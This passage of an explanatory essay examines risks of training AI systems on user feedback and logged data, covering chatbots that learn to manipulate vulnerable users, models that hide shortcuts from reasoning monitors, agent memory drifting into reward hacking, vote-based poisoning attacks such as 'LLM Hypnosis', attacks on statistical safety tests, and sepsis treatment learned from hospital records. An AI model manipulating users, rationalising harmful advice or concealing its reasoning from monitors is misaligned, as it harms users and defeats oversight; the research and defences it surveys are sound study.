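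Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, in which each detector removes one form of manipulation but leaves the incentive for the next. Google reported a related effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share taken without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

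### Reasoning that justifies the reward

A monitor might catch manipulation by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The researchers tested this with a therapy model trained on simulated users, 10% of whom were gameable, by asking it to explain its goals in a private scratchpad. Occasionally the model wrote openly about exploiting the user's dependence. Far more often it justified the harmful advice as good for the user, which the researchers call "RL-induced motivated reasoning".

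In the most extreme test, according to the user's profile, thousands of doctors were certain he would die if he took methamphetamine. One of the 20 replies advised him not to take it. The reasoning in another was that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right".

Training never rewarded or penalised written reasoning, so the reasoning became distorted as a side effect of rewarding the replies. A monitor that searches for stated bad intentions would miss most of these cases. The instructions may have influenced the scratchpad's wording, since they told the model to keep asking why it wanted each goal. The researchers describe these instructions as very extreme.

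### Objections and replies

One objection to the experiment is that all the feedback was simulated. The researchers accept that their users are not representative and that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They reply that the risk remains even if only a small minority of real users resemble the simulated ones. People like validation, often rate a reply before its consequences appear, and cannot see everything an agent does. The researchers also cite a study in which real annotators gave better ratings to answers that misled them, though the stakes were lower.

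According to the accompanying post, the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. In April 2025, 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been 10 million people. If each received ten replies a week and rated one in a thousand, they would supply 100,000 ratings a week, more than the number of therapy openings in the whole experiment. That volume makes targeting possible, but the calculation doesn't show how often targeting happens. OpenAI's accounts of its GPT-4o update describe widespread flattery, not flattery aimed at particular people.

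In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen reports on UK AI Security Institute research with nearly 100,000 real people. Over time, some people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and emotional conversations brought no lasting psychosocial benefit. Gausen argues that training on short-term preferences may select for features that seem good at first but harm people later. This supports the researchers' assumption that ratings can be short-sighted, but it doesn't show a model learning from people's ratings to target them.

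Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimise user feedback, including Chai's. This is at most suggestive, because such apps may attract more vulnerable people, and Chai's published method only chose among replies from a fixed model.

Another objection is that the models tested are all small by the standards of 2026. Harmful behaviour increased not only in Llama but also in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, since theirs relied on random sampling. A larger model may also be better at inferring who is gameable. But a current model might have more robust safety training, and a current judge might recognise the subtle discouragement that GPT-4o-mini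 missed. The results do not show which effect would be greater.

The most interesting objection is that the profiles practically told the chatbot whom to manipulate, by calling those users gullible. The researchers answered it with four further experiments, each with 50% gameable users:

- **Favourite colour.** Gameable users liked red and the others blue. The chatbot learned harmful behaviour faster than with the original profiles, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.
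- **Clear difference in the message.** There was no profile, but gameable users' opening messages leaned visibly towards the harmful choice. Again the chatbot learned faster.
- **Subtle difference in the message.** The chatbot struggled to separate the groups after one message but did better after two.
- **Identical openings.** Only the user's second message could reveal the group. In the end, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and so were 20% of those with the others.

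These results show that the word "gullible" was unnecessary, but not that a subtle cue is enough when gameable users are rare. Given the satisfaction scores above, harmful advice raises the expected score only if the chance that a user is gameable exceeds 55%. If half of users are gameable, a cue that is 1.25 times as common among them as among other users is enough to pass that threshold. If only 2% are gameable, the cue has to be about 61 times as common. The original profiles were that clear because the researchers wrote them to separate the groups. A real chat history will usually be less clear but much longer, and the researchers used the profiles partly as a stand-in for what a system could learn over many conversations.

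### Drift through an agent's memory

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examines agents that record their experience and consult it in later tasks, without retraining. One experiment measured how often a coding agent refused harmful programming requests and how often attacks succeeded, first without memory and then with strategies distilled from the agent's earlier work. Another experiment used memories of past successes and failures, some written by hand and others built up through simulated conversations with users.

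The researchers found that as an agent's memory grew, its safety could decay, and it could also begin to hack its reward during deployment by following simple rules associated with high scores in the past. A customer-service agent whose notes link refunds with top ratings might start offering refunds that nobody asked for. This reward hacking requires no training step, so it would not trigger a test at a company that tests only new checkpoints.

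The decline can be sudden. In one experiment, an agent's safety remained stable until it collapsed at round 60, so a test at round 50 would have missed the problem. A commenter on the post by Williams and colleagues suggested testing the model with each user's memory after every so many changes to it. The reply was that such tests could take little enough compute to run periodically for all users, and would probably detect some but not all of the harmful behaviour.

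## Users who give false feedback on purpose

The users discussed so far gave sincere feedback, even when they rewarded flattery or bad advice. Other users vote for replies they know to be false or offensive, because they want to change the system or see whether they can.

### Tay: learning or repeating?

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users of the message board 4chan soon began sending it racist and antisemitic material, and Tay posted much of it. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack.

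Users changed what Tay posted, but many of the worst tweets came from a "repeat after me" function, which made Tay post whatever a user typed next. Repeating text requires no learning, and removing the function would have ended the problem.

Users may also have changed what Tay wrote to other people, but this is less certain. Microsoft's first statement, quoted by Ingram (2016), suggested that they had: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, Tay "internalized" some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted. In the report's example, Tay answered an innocent question about the comedian Ricky Gervais with a garbled line about Hitler and atheism.

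But Microsoft had built Tay partly on anonymised public data, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, so such a line could have been in the system before any troll arrived. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), the computer scientist Kristian Hammond doubted that "learning" was the right word for recording, slicing and reassembling strings of words. We would need Tay's answers to the same prompts before and after the attack to tell whether the attack changed them. Tay is good evidence that people will attack a public chatbot within hours, but we can't learn much from it about what false feedback does to training.

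### How Meta's researchers estimated trust

Meta planned for trolls when it released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to adults in the United States in 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each message, with a list of reasons after a thumbs-down. The team planned to filter the data by user, then retrain the model on it in large batches.

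To develop the filter, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, took messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each invented user. Half of these users were trolls, and ordinary trolls reversed 80% of their labels. The researchers trained a small classifier on 200 of these messages and measured its errors on 1,000 clean ones.

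The filters estimate trust by cross-checking. Software splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and has it predict the labels in the part left out. Trust in a single label is the probability that this model gives to the label the user chose:

$$f = y\,p + (1-y)(1-p)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the user marked the message unsafe and 0 if safe, and *p* is the predicted probability that it is unsafe. One method then combines this with the average trust in the same user's other labels:

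$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,\bar f_{\text{user}}$$

Suppose the model gives a user's label a probability of 0.4. With α = 0.5, the score is 0.65 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but 0.30 if they average 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps the label only in the first case. Another method removes all feedback from users who disagree with the model too often, then removes suspicious labels from the remaining users.

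The table gives the classifier's error rates. The trolls in the last column submit only offensive messages that are hard to recognise, and mark them all as safe.

| Filter | No trolls | Trolls who reverse labels | Trolls who mark offensive messages as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove users, then labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
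| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The two methods that combine a user's history with individual labels did best against trolls who reverse labels. All four filters did worse than no filter against the trolls in the last column. The cross-checking model learns from the same corrupted data, and Ju and colleagues suspect that it failed partly because nobody had labelled messages of this kind correctly. The filter that removed suspicious labels caught only 12% of the false labels, and 71% of what it removed was good data.

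False alarms were common even where filtering worked. With the method that reached 12%, 46% of the removed examples were not the troll data it was designed to find. The researchers don't report how many of these came from honest users.

In another test, on 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations, the combined score was better at detecting poor-quality messages than a method that evaluated each message alone. But this test covered what people typed, not how they voted, so it doesn't show that the filter can detect a dishonest thumbs-up.

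### One user's votes can change a model for everyone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that an ordinary user, who can't write the model's replies or edit the training data, can plant false claims or bad habits just by choosing prompts and voting on the replies. The planted claims and habits then appear in other people's conversations. The researchers simulated a company's training with open models of seven billion parameters, using a public dataset in place of honest feedback. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker.

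The researchers first asked the trained model to choose between a true and a false answer. It chose a false claim about an invented animal 51 to 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, compared with 5% before training. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

The effect was much weaker when the researchers asked an open question. The model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, even when 2,000 of 5,000 training examples were false. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time.

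Code was a worrying exception, because after training with 200 false examples, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended tasks contained a security flaw that the attacker had favoured. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model between existing behaviours is easier than making it contradict what it has learned. A programmer who runs the code may not notice the flaw, so honest votes might not correct it.

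The attack also worked when honest feedback far outnumbered false feedback. With 100 false examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the false votes all pushing in one direction, while the honest votes mostly concern other subjects and do not cancel them. If so, popular subjects should be safer than obscure ones, because more honest users will vote on them. In pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a large body of text, the number of false examples may also matter more than their share of the data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites a finding that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model of any size.

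The experiments used small models and few subjects, and nobody attacked a real product, which might have filters that outsiders can't see. The result also depended on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of replies, the reported effect was 11% in the two-answer test and 5% in open answers. These effects are far smaller than the main results, though the researchers call them comparable.

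### A few false records can defeat a safety test

A statistical safety test can also fail, because it too depends on data. Ozisik and Thomas, in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied methods that promise, with a chosen probability, never to replace a baseline policy with a worse one. The test estimates the new policy's performance from old records, subtracts a margin for chance, and approves the policy only if the result is at least as good as the baseline. One version calculates

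$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,G_i \;-\; b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where *N* is the number of records, *G* is an outcome between 0 and 1, *w* is the record's likelihood ratio, *b* is the largest possible ratio, and δ is the accepted error rate.

The danger comes from *w*. If a record contains ten decisions in a row that the new policy is three times as likely to make as the old one, its weight is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. This is correct for genuine records, because they will rarely contain such a sequence. But a false record can combine the largest possible weight with a perfect outcome. Adding *k* such records raises the average by about *bk*/*N*, which is more than the margin once

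$$k > \sqrt{\frac{N\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}$$

With 1,500 genuine records and a 5% error rate, this takes 49 false records. The largest weight cancels out, so when it is very large, the genuine records hardly matter. More data doesn't solve the problem, because with 150,000 genuine records an attacker would need about 475 false ones, which is only 0.3% of the data instead of 3.2%.

In two simulations by Ozisik and Thomas with 1,500 genuine records, 49 false records were enough to make the test almost always approve a new policy it should have rejected. In one, an agent had to cross a grid of nine squares, and the new policy scored 0.728 against the baseline's 0.797. In the other, a policy chose the settings that determine a simulated diabetic patient's insulin dose before a meal, and the new policy scored 0.145 against the baseline's 0.218.

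A single false record was enough to distort the result of a popular variant of the test. This variant divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 and usually makes it more accurate. But if 1,500 genuine records have an average weight of 1, one false record with a weight of 59,049 carries more than 97% of the total weight.

This is a worst case because the imagined attacker knows both policies, all the data and the details of the test. An ordinary recording error is unlikely to be as damaging. But Ozisik and Thomas point out that 49 records could be one morning's data from a wrongly set insulin pump, so the threat isn't limited to malicious people.

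Their more robust method, Panacea, caps the weights. The user states how many records might be false and how much they may inflate the estimate, and the software calculates the cap. For 49 false records and a permitted inflation of 0.1, the cap is about 3.1, because 49 records with that weight can add only about 0.1 to an average over 1,549 records.

With that limit, the standard test rejected the bad policies in both simulations at every number of false records tried, up to about 150. One variant of the test had accepted a bad policy after a single false record. In the diabetes simulation, a strict limit prevented this even with 64 false records, but with a loose limit, one was again enough. The limit also reduces the weight of genuine records, so the test will more often keep the old policy when the new one is better.

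Panacea's guarantee holds only if the upper bound the user sets on the number of false records is correct. The simulations gave Panacea the exact number, which a hospital or chatbot developer wouldn't know. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) also requires an upper bound on the number of reversed labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same kind of guarantee to language models. Any such guarantee can fail if somebody corrupts the data behind it, whereas extreme weights are a problem only for tests that use likelihood ratios.

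### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to limit each user's influence on training. In 2016, MIT Technology Review listed preventing Tay from learning from a single user among the obvious fixes. If a company counts at most five votes per user in each training round, an attacker who needs 100 votes in one round must control 20 accounts. The limit helps only if accounts are hard to create. It also discards feedback from the most active honest users, who may be the only people who vote on an obscure subject.

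Weighting votes by reliability uses the data more fully, but it treats disagreement as a sign of dishonesty. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that honest annotators also differ systematically from one another. For example, members of a small community might affectionately use a word that most people consider an insult. If a third of their messages contain the word, and they correctly mark these as safe, a model trained on everyone's labels may disagree with them a third of the time. A filter that removes users above 30% disagreement would then discard all their feedback, including the undisputed two thirds.

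Ju and colleagues did not include an honest minority in their simulations, so the filter's effect on such users is unknown. The filter could also make sycophancy worse. If most users reward flattery, those who vote against it will look unreliable, and the filter will remove the feedback most needed to correct it. A developer could reduce this risk by having people review a user's votes before excluding that user, and by checking which groups the filter removes most often.

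With trusted audit data, a developer can avoid judging users by majority opinion. The developer pays experts to label a small set of examples and tests every update on it, regardless of how many votes support the update. Correct labels for hard cases might also have helped against the trolls who defeated Meta's filters. But an audit can find only the problems it covers, and the people who design it can overlook a minority as easily as a filter can. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes a method that tests candidate updates on a small set of harmful requests before applying them. The method worked on some types of risk that the attack had not used, and even when part of the set was corrupted, but it takes extra computation and memory.

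A developer can also wait before training on new feedback. This gives staff time to notice a burst of similar votes or a group of new accounts, which would have been useful against an attack as obvious as the one on Tay. But the delay makes the data less on-policy, and honest corrections take longer to reach users. It also does little against a patient attacker. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the model trained on stored votes, and waiting another month would not have made the false votes look any different.

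Researchers are also trying to make training itself tolerate false votes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes a lack of defences against deliberate attacks on stored feedback and proposes versions of DPO that withstand a limited number of reversed preferences. These versions may not stop an attacker who also writes the prompts, as in *LLM Hypnosis*, because reversed votes are then only part of the attack.

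## Learning sepsis treatment from hospital records

Data can mislead even when nobody has tampered with it. Hospital records show what doctors did but often omit their reasons. The AI Clinician, a well-known attempt to learn from such records, recommends treatment for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give sepsis patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors differ widely in how much of each they give, so a better policy might save many lives.

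### How the AI Clinician learned

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), by Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues, used records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps, with 48 variables for each step, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. They then built the policy in four stages:

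1. Software sorted the patients' conditions into 750 groups, or states.
2. The researchers divided the doses of fluids and of vasopressors into five levels each, including zero, which gave 25 possible actions.
3. They counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each action. This produced a simulated intensive-care unit. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
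4. An algorithm searched the simulation for the best action in each state. A patient who survived for 90 days earned a reward of 100, and one who died earned −100.

The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

where *T* is the probability of moving to state *s*′, *R* is the reward on arriving there, *V* is the value of continuing from there, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The algorithm started with a random policy, calculated these values, switched to the best action in each state, and repeated this until nothing changed.

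The researchers built 500 such models and chose the policy with the best cautious estimate of its value. They tested it on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, using off-policy evaluation. The doctors' policy had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI policy 84.5. With rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death, a value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, roughly half the 16.4% who actually died in hospital. The AI policy would have given less fluid on average, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

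The researchers also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to those the system recommended. A press release, Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, said the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. But no doctor had used its advice to treat a patient, and the paper called for clinical trials.

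### The theory of treatment in stages

Statisticians had been studying such problems since the 1980s. James Robins and Susan Murphy developed much of the theory of *dynamic treatment regimes*. A regime is a sequence of rules, one for each decision, for choosing a treatment based on the patient's history. One rule might be to start a vasopressor if blood pressure is still low four hours after the patient receives fluids. The AI Clinician uses a simplified regime based only on the patient's current state.

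Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, set out two conditions for estimating a regime's results from old records:

- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice must be unrelated to how each patient would fare under each treatment.
- **Every relevant action tried.** If the new policy might choose a treatment for patients with some history, doctors must sometimes have chosen it for such patients too. Statisticians call this positivity or overlap.

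If both hold, the value of the new policy is

$$V_{\text{new}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[Y\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A_t\mid H_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A_t\mid H_t)}\right]$$

where *Y* is the outcome, *A* the treatment at step *t* and *H* the history up to that point. This is the earlier likelihood-ratio identity, extended to a series of decisions.

No statistical test can confirm the first condition, and it is rarely plausible in intensive care. Doctors see and hear things from patients that never reach the records. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics. If those patients die more often, the delay in antibiotics will look more harmful than it was.

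### Why so few patients count

Even when both conditions hold, the product of the ratios can become extreme, as it did in the earlier example of a 200-token reply. Suppose the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the doctors to make each of the 20 decisions in one patient's record. The weight on that record is then 1.2²⁰, or about 38. If the ratio were 0.8 at each step, the weight would be about 0.01. In a 500-token reply, even a 1% increase in each token's probability gives a weight of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145.

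A few patients can therefore determine the whole estimate. The *effective sample size* measures how many equally weighted patients would give a similarly reliable result. A common formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 99 patients each have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50.5, the average weight is 1, but the effective sample size is about 4.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured this for a sepsis policy they had learned from the same Boston database. Their policy always chose a single action, so any patient whose doctor departed from it even once had a weight of zero. On average, only 25 of 3,855 patients had weights above zero. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients.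 Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

This is roughly what we should expect. If doctors agree with a policy 70% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, they agree with it at all 13 steps for only about 1% of patients, or 37 out of 3,855.

The AI Clinician's evaluation avoided weights of zero by assuming that the system would follow its own recommendation 99% of the time and choose among the other 24 actions 1% of the time. This kept every patient in the calculation, but with very unequal weights. If the 1% is spread evenly, one disagreement between the doctor and the system makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than if they had agreed, other things being equal.

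### The dispute over the evidence

Gottesman and colleagues compared four ways of estimating their policy's value. The two that did not divide by the sum of the weights gave results many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The other two gave more realistic results but could not clearly distinguish the learned policy from the doctors' policy. One of them gave the highest value to a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, because the only patients whose treatment matched that policy were those well enough to need neither.

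They also examined the argument that mortality is lowest when doctors' doses match the recommendations. Their own learned policy produced this pattern, but so did a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, the three policies' mortality curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so patients whose doses are far from the recommended ones are mostly very sick. The AI Clinician's researchers had divided doses in the same way, so their mortality finding is weak evidence that the recommendations were better, although the critique didn't test the AI Clinician itself. Three of those researchers, including Komorowski, co-authored the critique, which appeared several months before the AI Clinician paper.

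Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the 500 models in the AI Clinician paper, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' policy. They argued that the evaluation ignored difficult cases, a flaw that can also give a high score to a policy of never treating critical patients. When a patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but barely affects the AI policy's estimated score if that policy would have acted differently. A policy could therefore improve its score by disagreeing with doctors about the patients most likely to die.

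Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug estimate was biased towards healthy patients but that the estimate for their own policy was not, since it gave more vasopressors than doctors did. They added that patients drop out of the calculation whenever the two policies differ, whichever was right. These are reasonable points, but they don't show that the remaining patients were typical. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions had matched the recommended action. This makes the individual recommendations less unusual, but it doesn't mean that many patients' whole treatment matched.

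Jeter and colleagues also tried to rebuild the system. In one patient's record, blood pressure stayed below the usual target for much of a 15-hour period, and their version recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that Jeter's team had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They were right that one patient in a different model is weak evidence about the original. But Gottesman and colleagues had found a similar tendency in their own policies, which recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients aggressively and many still die, so an algorithm can rate a rarely tried option as better.

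The two groups also disagreed about the reward. The AI Clinician's reward depended only on survival, so the system would receive 100 both for a patient who recovered quickly and for one who survived with permanent kidney damage after hours of low blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues wanted intermediate rewards for goals such as keeping blood pressure normal. Komorowski and colleagues answered that treatments which improve short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) similarly warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that a system rewarded only for blood pressure might give harmful doses of vasopressors. Survival is probably the better main goal here, but researchers who use it need to check separately for harm that patients survive.

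The recommendations also depend on technical choices that have little to do with medicine. Gottesman and colleagues used a simple method to group patients into 100 states, then repeated the grouping from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* reports that the input variables, the length of the time steps, the reward and the random seed can all significantly change what another algorithm recommends for sepsis.

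Komorowski and colleagues said in their reply that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to direct patients' doses. They presented it as a demonstration that reinforcement learning could help with sepsis decisions, a much more modest claim, which the evidence supports.

### Allowing for what nobody recorded

Researchers can't remove unmeasured confounding with a formula, but they can ask how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use a number Γ (gamma) to limit how far hidden factors may change the odds of receiving a treatment:

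$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\le\frac{e/(1-e)}{\tilde e/(1-\tilde e)}\le\Gamma$$

Here *ẽ* is the probability of the treatment estimated from the records, and *e* is the true probability once hidden factors are included. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. Larger values give each patient's weight, 1/*e*, a range instead of a single value:

$$1+\frac{1}{\Gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\tilde e}-1\right)\le\frac{1}{e}\le1+\Gamma\left(\frac{1}{\tilde e}-1\right)$$

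In the invented example near the start, 14 of 20 patients recovered on treatment B, compared with 48 of 80 on treatment A. Doctors gave B with probability 0.2, so each patient on B has a weight of 5. If a hidden factor could change the odds of treatment by a quarter (Γ = 1.25), the weight could be anywhere from 4.2 to 6. In the worst case for B, the patients who recovered all have weight 4.2 and the others all have weight 6, which reduces B's recovery rate from 70% to 62%. The same calculation in A's favour raises its rate from 60% to 62%. A hidden factor of this size could therefore explain B's entire advantage.

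Kallus and Zhou choose the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline. If Γ is large enough to cover the real confounding, the new policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error. In this example, their method would keep the baseline once Γ passed about 1.25.

Researchers can't determine the right value of Γ from the data, even by collecting more records. They can compare it with the influence of a factor they did record, such as age, but choosing Γ is still a judgement. If Γ is too small, the guarantee fails, and if it is too large, the method rejects real improvements.

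Confounding in real data can be serious. Kallus and Zhou tested their method with data from the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone therapy after menopause. Women on the therapy had 40 to 50% less coronary heart disease in the observational study, but researchers stopped the hormone treatment early in the parallel randomised trial because the rate of that disease was dangerously high.

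Confounding becomes much worse over a series of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has no effect. Suppose half the patients are strong and will recover, half are weak and will not, and doctors are slightly more likely to treat the strong ones. With Γ = 1.2 in their version of the bound, doctors could treat strong patients with a probability of about 52% at each step and weak patients with a probability of about 48%. After 20 decisions, a patient who was treated every time is about six times as likely to be strong as weak. About 86% of these patients recover, compared with 14% of those who were never treated. The useless treatment would look highly effective even with unlimited data.

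Their solution is to assume that hidden factors affect only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival. In a sepsis simulation, they generated records with strong confounding in that decision, at Γ = 5. Their method still showed that immediate antibiotics were better, and the conclusion held for Γ up to 5.6, while a simpler bound failed above 1.75. But the result depends on later decisions being free of hidden influences, which researchers can't confirm from real records. The simulated patients also faced at most five decisions, and the researchers found estimation difficult beyond ten.

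### Pessimism about rare treatments

A different remedy deals with treatments that doctors have seldom tried. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, estimate the expected reward of each treatment and subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\tilde r(h,a)=\hat r(h,a)-c\,u(h,a)$$

Here *r̂* is the estimated reward for treatment *a* after history *h*, *u* is the uncertainty about what would happen next, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a common treatment has an estimated reward of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.05, while a rare one has 0.75 and 0.30. Without a penalty, the algorithm chooses the rare treatment. With *c* = 1, the scores become 0.55 and 0.45, so it chooses the common one.

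This makes an algorithm less likely to recommend withholding treatment from very sick patients just because doctors have rarely done so. The AI Clinician had a cruder version of this protection, which excluded transitions with fewer than five examples.

In a simulation with 200 patients, Zhang and colleagues got the best results with a penalty of *c* = 50. The policy did worse with no penalty, and also with *c* = 100, because it then put avoiding uncertainty ahead of good outcomes. When the simulated doctors had tried both options almost equally often, small penalties worked best. A pessimistic algorithm may also reject a rare treatment that is better.

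Pessimism also does not correct for confounding. If doctors often give a drug to patients who would have recovered anyway, the records will contain many examples of its use, so the penalty will be small and the drug will look more effective than it is.

Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to 16,265 sepsis patients from the Boston database, limiting each patient to three decisions and basing the reward on a score of organ damage. A moderate penalty again did best, and their method had higher estimated values than four alternatives. But those values came from off-policy evaluation with likelihood ratios, so the comparison has some of the problems the critics had identified. Using only three decisions should help keep the weights from exploding, though it leaves out most of a typical stay.

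### Testing the advice on doctors

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment that tested how doctors respond to this kind of advice, using the AI Clinician and 24 patient scenarios instead of patients under treatment. The researchers chose some scenarios in which the AI's suggestions resembled the original doctors' doses and some in which they differed. Such an experiment can show whether advice changes a prescription, but not whether the change would help the patient.

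*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) adds an independent standard, expert ratings of the quality of possible treatment combinations. Critical-care physicians received AI advice on sepsis cases, and the researchers could compare the physicians' choices with the expert ratings as well as with the advice. They also distinguished between plans the AI mentioned, similar plans and all others, since advice may influence a doctor who does not follow it exactly. Using expert ratings tests the advice better than measuring agreement alone, but the ratings are still a substitute for patients' outcomes. A trial with real patients would have to measure survival and complications when doctors actually use the system.

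### What logged chats can show

A chatbot developer can log the exact probability of each reply, which hospitals cannot do for doctors' decisions. Logging the full input as well removes one source of confounding, because two users with identical inputs get different replies only by chance.

But the log has to be complete, including the system prompt, stored memories, sampling settings and any rule that decides which model answers. Namkoong and colleagues note that even automated systems at technology companies depend on information that nobody logs. If a router sends harder questions to a stronger model and the log omits the basis for that choice, the stronger model may appear to satisfy fewer users.

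Weights can explode even when the probabilities are known. Suppose a new model raises or lowers the probability of each token by about 10%, independently of the others. For replies of 500 tokens, 100,000 logged conversations would then have an effective sample size of only about 700. If the typical change were 20%, the logs would be practically useless for this purpose. Gottesman and colleagues conclude in their guidelines that learning from medical records is most reliable for refining existing practice. Similarly, conversation logs can help a developer evaluate a new model only if it differs slightly from the one that produced them.

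Ratings create another problem because users decide whether to give them. Suppose 1,000 users get a plain answer that serves 800 of them well, and another 1,000 get a flattering answer that serves 700 well. Of the users served well, 1% of those who got the plain answer give a thumbs-up, compared with 3% of those who got the flattering one. In both groups, 2% of the users served badly give a thumbs-down. The plain answer gets 8 positive ratings out of 12, or 67%, and the flattering one gets 21 out of 27, or 78%. The flattering answer looks better even though it served fewer people well. Knowing the exact probability that the model would give each reply does not correct this, because the bias arises after the model has answered. Kallus and Zhou point out that missing outcomes can reintroduce confounding even in a randomised trial.

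The log also usually ends with the chat, so it won't show if a user leaves satisfied, follows bad medical advice and becomes ill a week later. The AI Clinician study had a milder version of this problem. Its second database did not record survival after 90 days, so the study used deaths in hospital instead. A chatbot developer often has no comparable record of outcomes and would need to follow up with users, or at least a sample of them, to find out what happened.

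No method can estimate from logs how users would respond to replies that the old model never gave. A language model may assign some tiny probability to almost any reply, which technically satisfies the positivity condition, but a reply with a probability of one in a billion is unlikely to appear in a million conversations. If the old model never told users plainly that they were wrong, the developer can't tell from its logs whether users would have come to appreciate it. The developer would have to try such replies, preferably by assigning them at random to some conversations. Choosing between two styles with equal probability also keeps the weights small. If the new policy changes only how the style is chosen, no conversation has a weight above 2, however long the replies are.

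## Insulin dosing and the statistical test before each update

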